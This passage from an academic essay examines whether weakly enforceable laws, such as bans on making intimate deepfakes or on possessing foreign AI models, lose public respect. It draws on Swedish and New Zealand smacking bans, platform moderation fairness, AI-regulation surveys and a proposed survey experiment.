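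Much of that change came before the ban, though. Support had fallen to about a quarter when the law took effect, so legislators were partly following public opinion. Bilz and Nadler, in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, raise the same problem with Sunstein's dog example, since cities may have passed those rules because owners' habits were already changing. Kai-Detlef Bussmann and colleagues compared parents in five European countries in 2007 and found harsh punishment least common in Sweden, which had a long-standing ban and a sustained campaign. Those countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the law's effect.

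New Zealand's ban was less well received. Parliament removed parents' legal defence for smacking in 2007, and two years later 87% of voters in a non-binding referendum said that a smack "as part of good parental correction" should not be a criminal offence. The question was leading, but the result still shows widespread opposition. Smacking was about as hard to detect in New Zealand as in Sweden. The more obvious difference is that Sweden's law followed a long shift in public opinion and New Zealand's came before one, which suggests that moral disagreement caused the backlash.

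Expressive theory therefore best supports a possession offence when the public already condemns the conduct or is coming to condemn it. It offers little support for a ban on downloading Chinese language models, which many users would regard as ordinary software. Publicity also matters, as it did with the marijuana reforms, because a law has little expressive effect on people who have never heard of it.

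### When companies decide

Placing duties on intermediaries solves much of the detection problem, but it can damage legitimacy in another way. A social network may remove a picture without asking the person who posted it for an explanation, and the decision may be made by software or by a contractor who has only a few seconds to decide. Listening and neutrality are central to procedural justice, so this kind of enforcement lacks much of what makes people accept decisions they dislike.

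The few relevant studies are consistent with that. Tyler and colleagues reported in 2021 that Facebook users who thought the company had treated them fairly when it removed a post were less likely to break its rules again. But as with the police research, people already inclined to follow the rules may have been more likely to call the process fair.

Mistakes could affect many people. If platforms acted on a million removal requests a year and got 2% wrong, to use invented numbers, 20,000 people would have a personal grievance. A ban on private creation that led to 50 prosecutions a year would give far fewer people direct experience of the law, though a prosecution is much more serious than a deleted picture. An effective duty that many people see applied could therefore reduce respect for the law more than an ineffective ban that few people notice.

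It is unclear whom those 20,000 people would blame. Some would be angry with the company and never learn that a statute had prompted its decision. That might protect the law's reputation, but it would also make it harder for citizens to know who is responsible for the rules they live under. The problem is more acute with payment companies, as when they cut off WikiLeaks.

Defenders of intermediary duties reasonably answer that these problems are not inherent in such duties. A statute can require notice, reasons and a later appeal decided by a person, and British website blocking already requires a court order. A classmate whose picture is spreading also has a claim to be heard, and would probably find a slow removal process less legitimate than a fast one.

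### What the public thinks of AI rules

Most people want more regulation of AI but doubt that governments will do it well. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 62% had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published the same month, about 70% thought AI regulation was necessary, and 43% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate.

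These answers fit badly with a simple version of the legitimacy claim. If doubts about enforcement quickly turned people against rules, fewer doubters would want more regulation. But people can want a rule without feeling bound by it, and the surveys asked about regulation in general, which most people probably take to mean rules for companies.

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed over 16,000 people in ten countries for a 2024 study and found that respondents generally considered it harmful to make or share sexual deepfakes without consent. A law against creating them should therefore meet little moral disagreement. Some respondents in countries that already had relevant laws admitted to such conduct, but the researchers did not test whether imperfect enforcement had lowered respect for those laws.

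### How to test the claim for AI

An experiment could separate the four mechanisms by telling people about fictional laws. Half the participants would read about a ban on making sexual images of real adults without consent, which most people would support. The other half would read about a ban on keeping a popular foreign AI model on a home computer, which many would think harmless. Within each half, the researchers would randomly give people one of four accounts of enforcement:

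- nothing about enforcement;
- police can't detect violations at home, so they catch almost nobody;
- police charge a few people whose computers they searched for other reasons;
- police use software that scans every computer.

Participants would then say how far they felt obliged to obey that law and the law in general. They would also report the result of a private coin flip for money, as in Mullen and Nadler's study, to show whether any loss of respect affected their behaviour. The researchers would need to ask separately about the risk of being caught, because someone who breaks a rule after learning that police can't detect violations may respect the law as much as before but no longer fear being caught.

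If the second account lowered respect for both laws compared with the first, that would support the legitimacy claim. If it lowered respect only for the ban on the foreign model, undetectability would matter mainly when people already disagreed with the rule. If only the third and fourth accounts lowered respect, the problem would be how police enforce such laws.

The experiment would have to be much larger than Nadler's. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 12,500 across all eight. A research council or a large university could afford an online survey of that size.

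Reading one paragraph about a law is different from living under it for years, so researchers should also follow people in American states that are about to criminalise private creation of intimate deepfakes, and in similar states that are not. They would interview the same people before the law passes, soon after it takes effect, and again two or three years later. The first interviews are essential because they provide a baseline, which the Swedish file-sharing surveys lacked because they began after a decade of weak enforcement. The later interviews would show whether attitudes change once people notice how few cases reach court.
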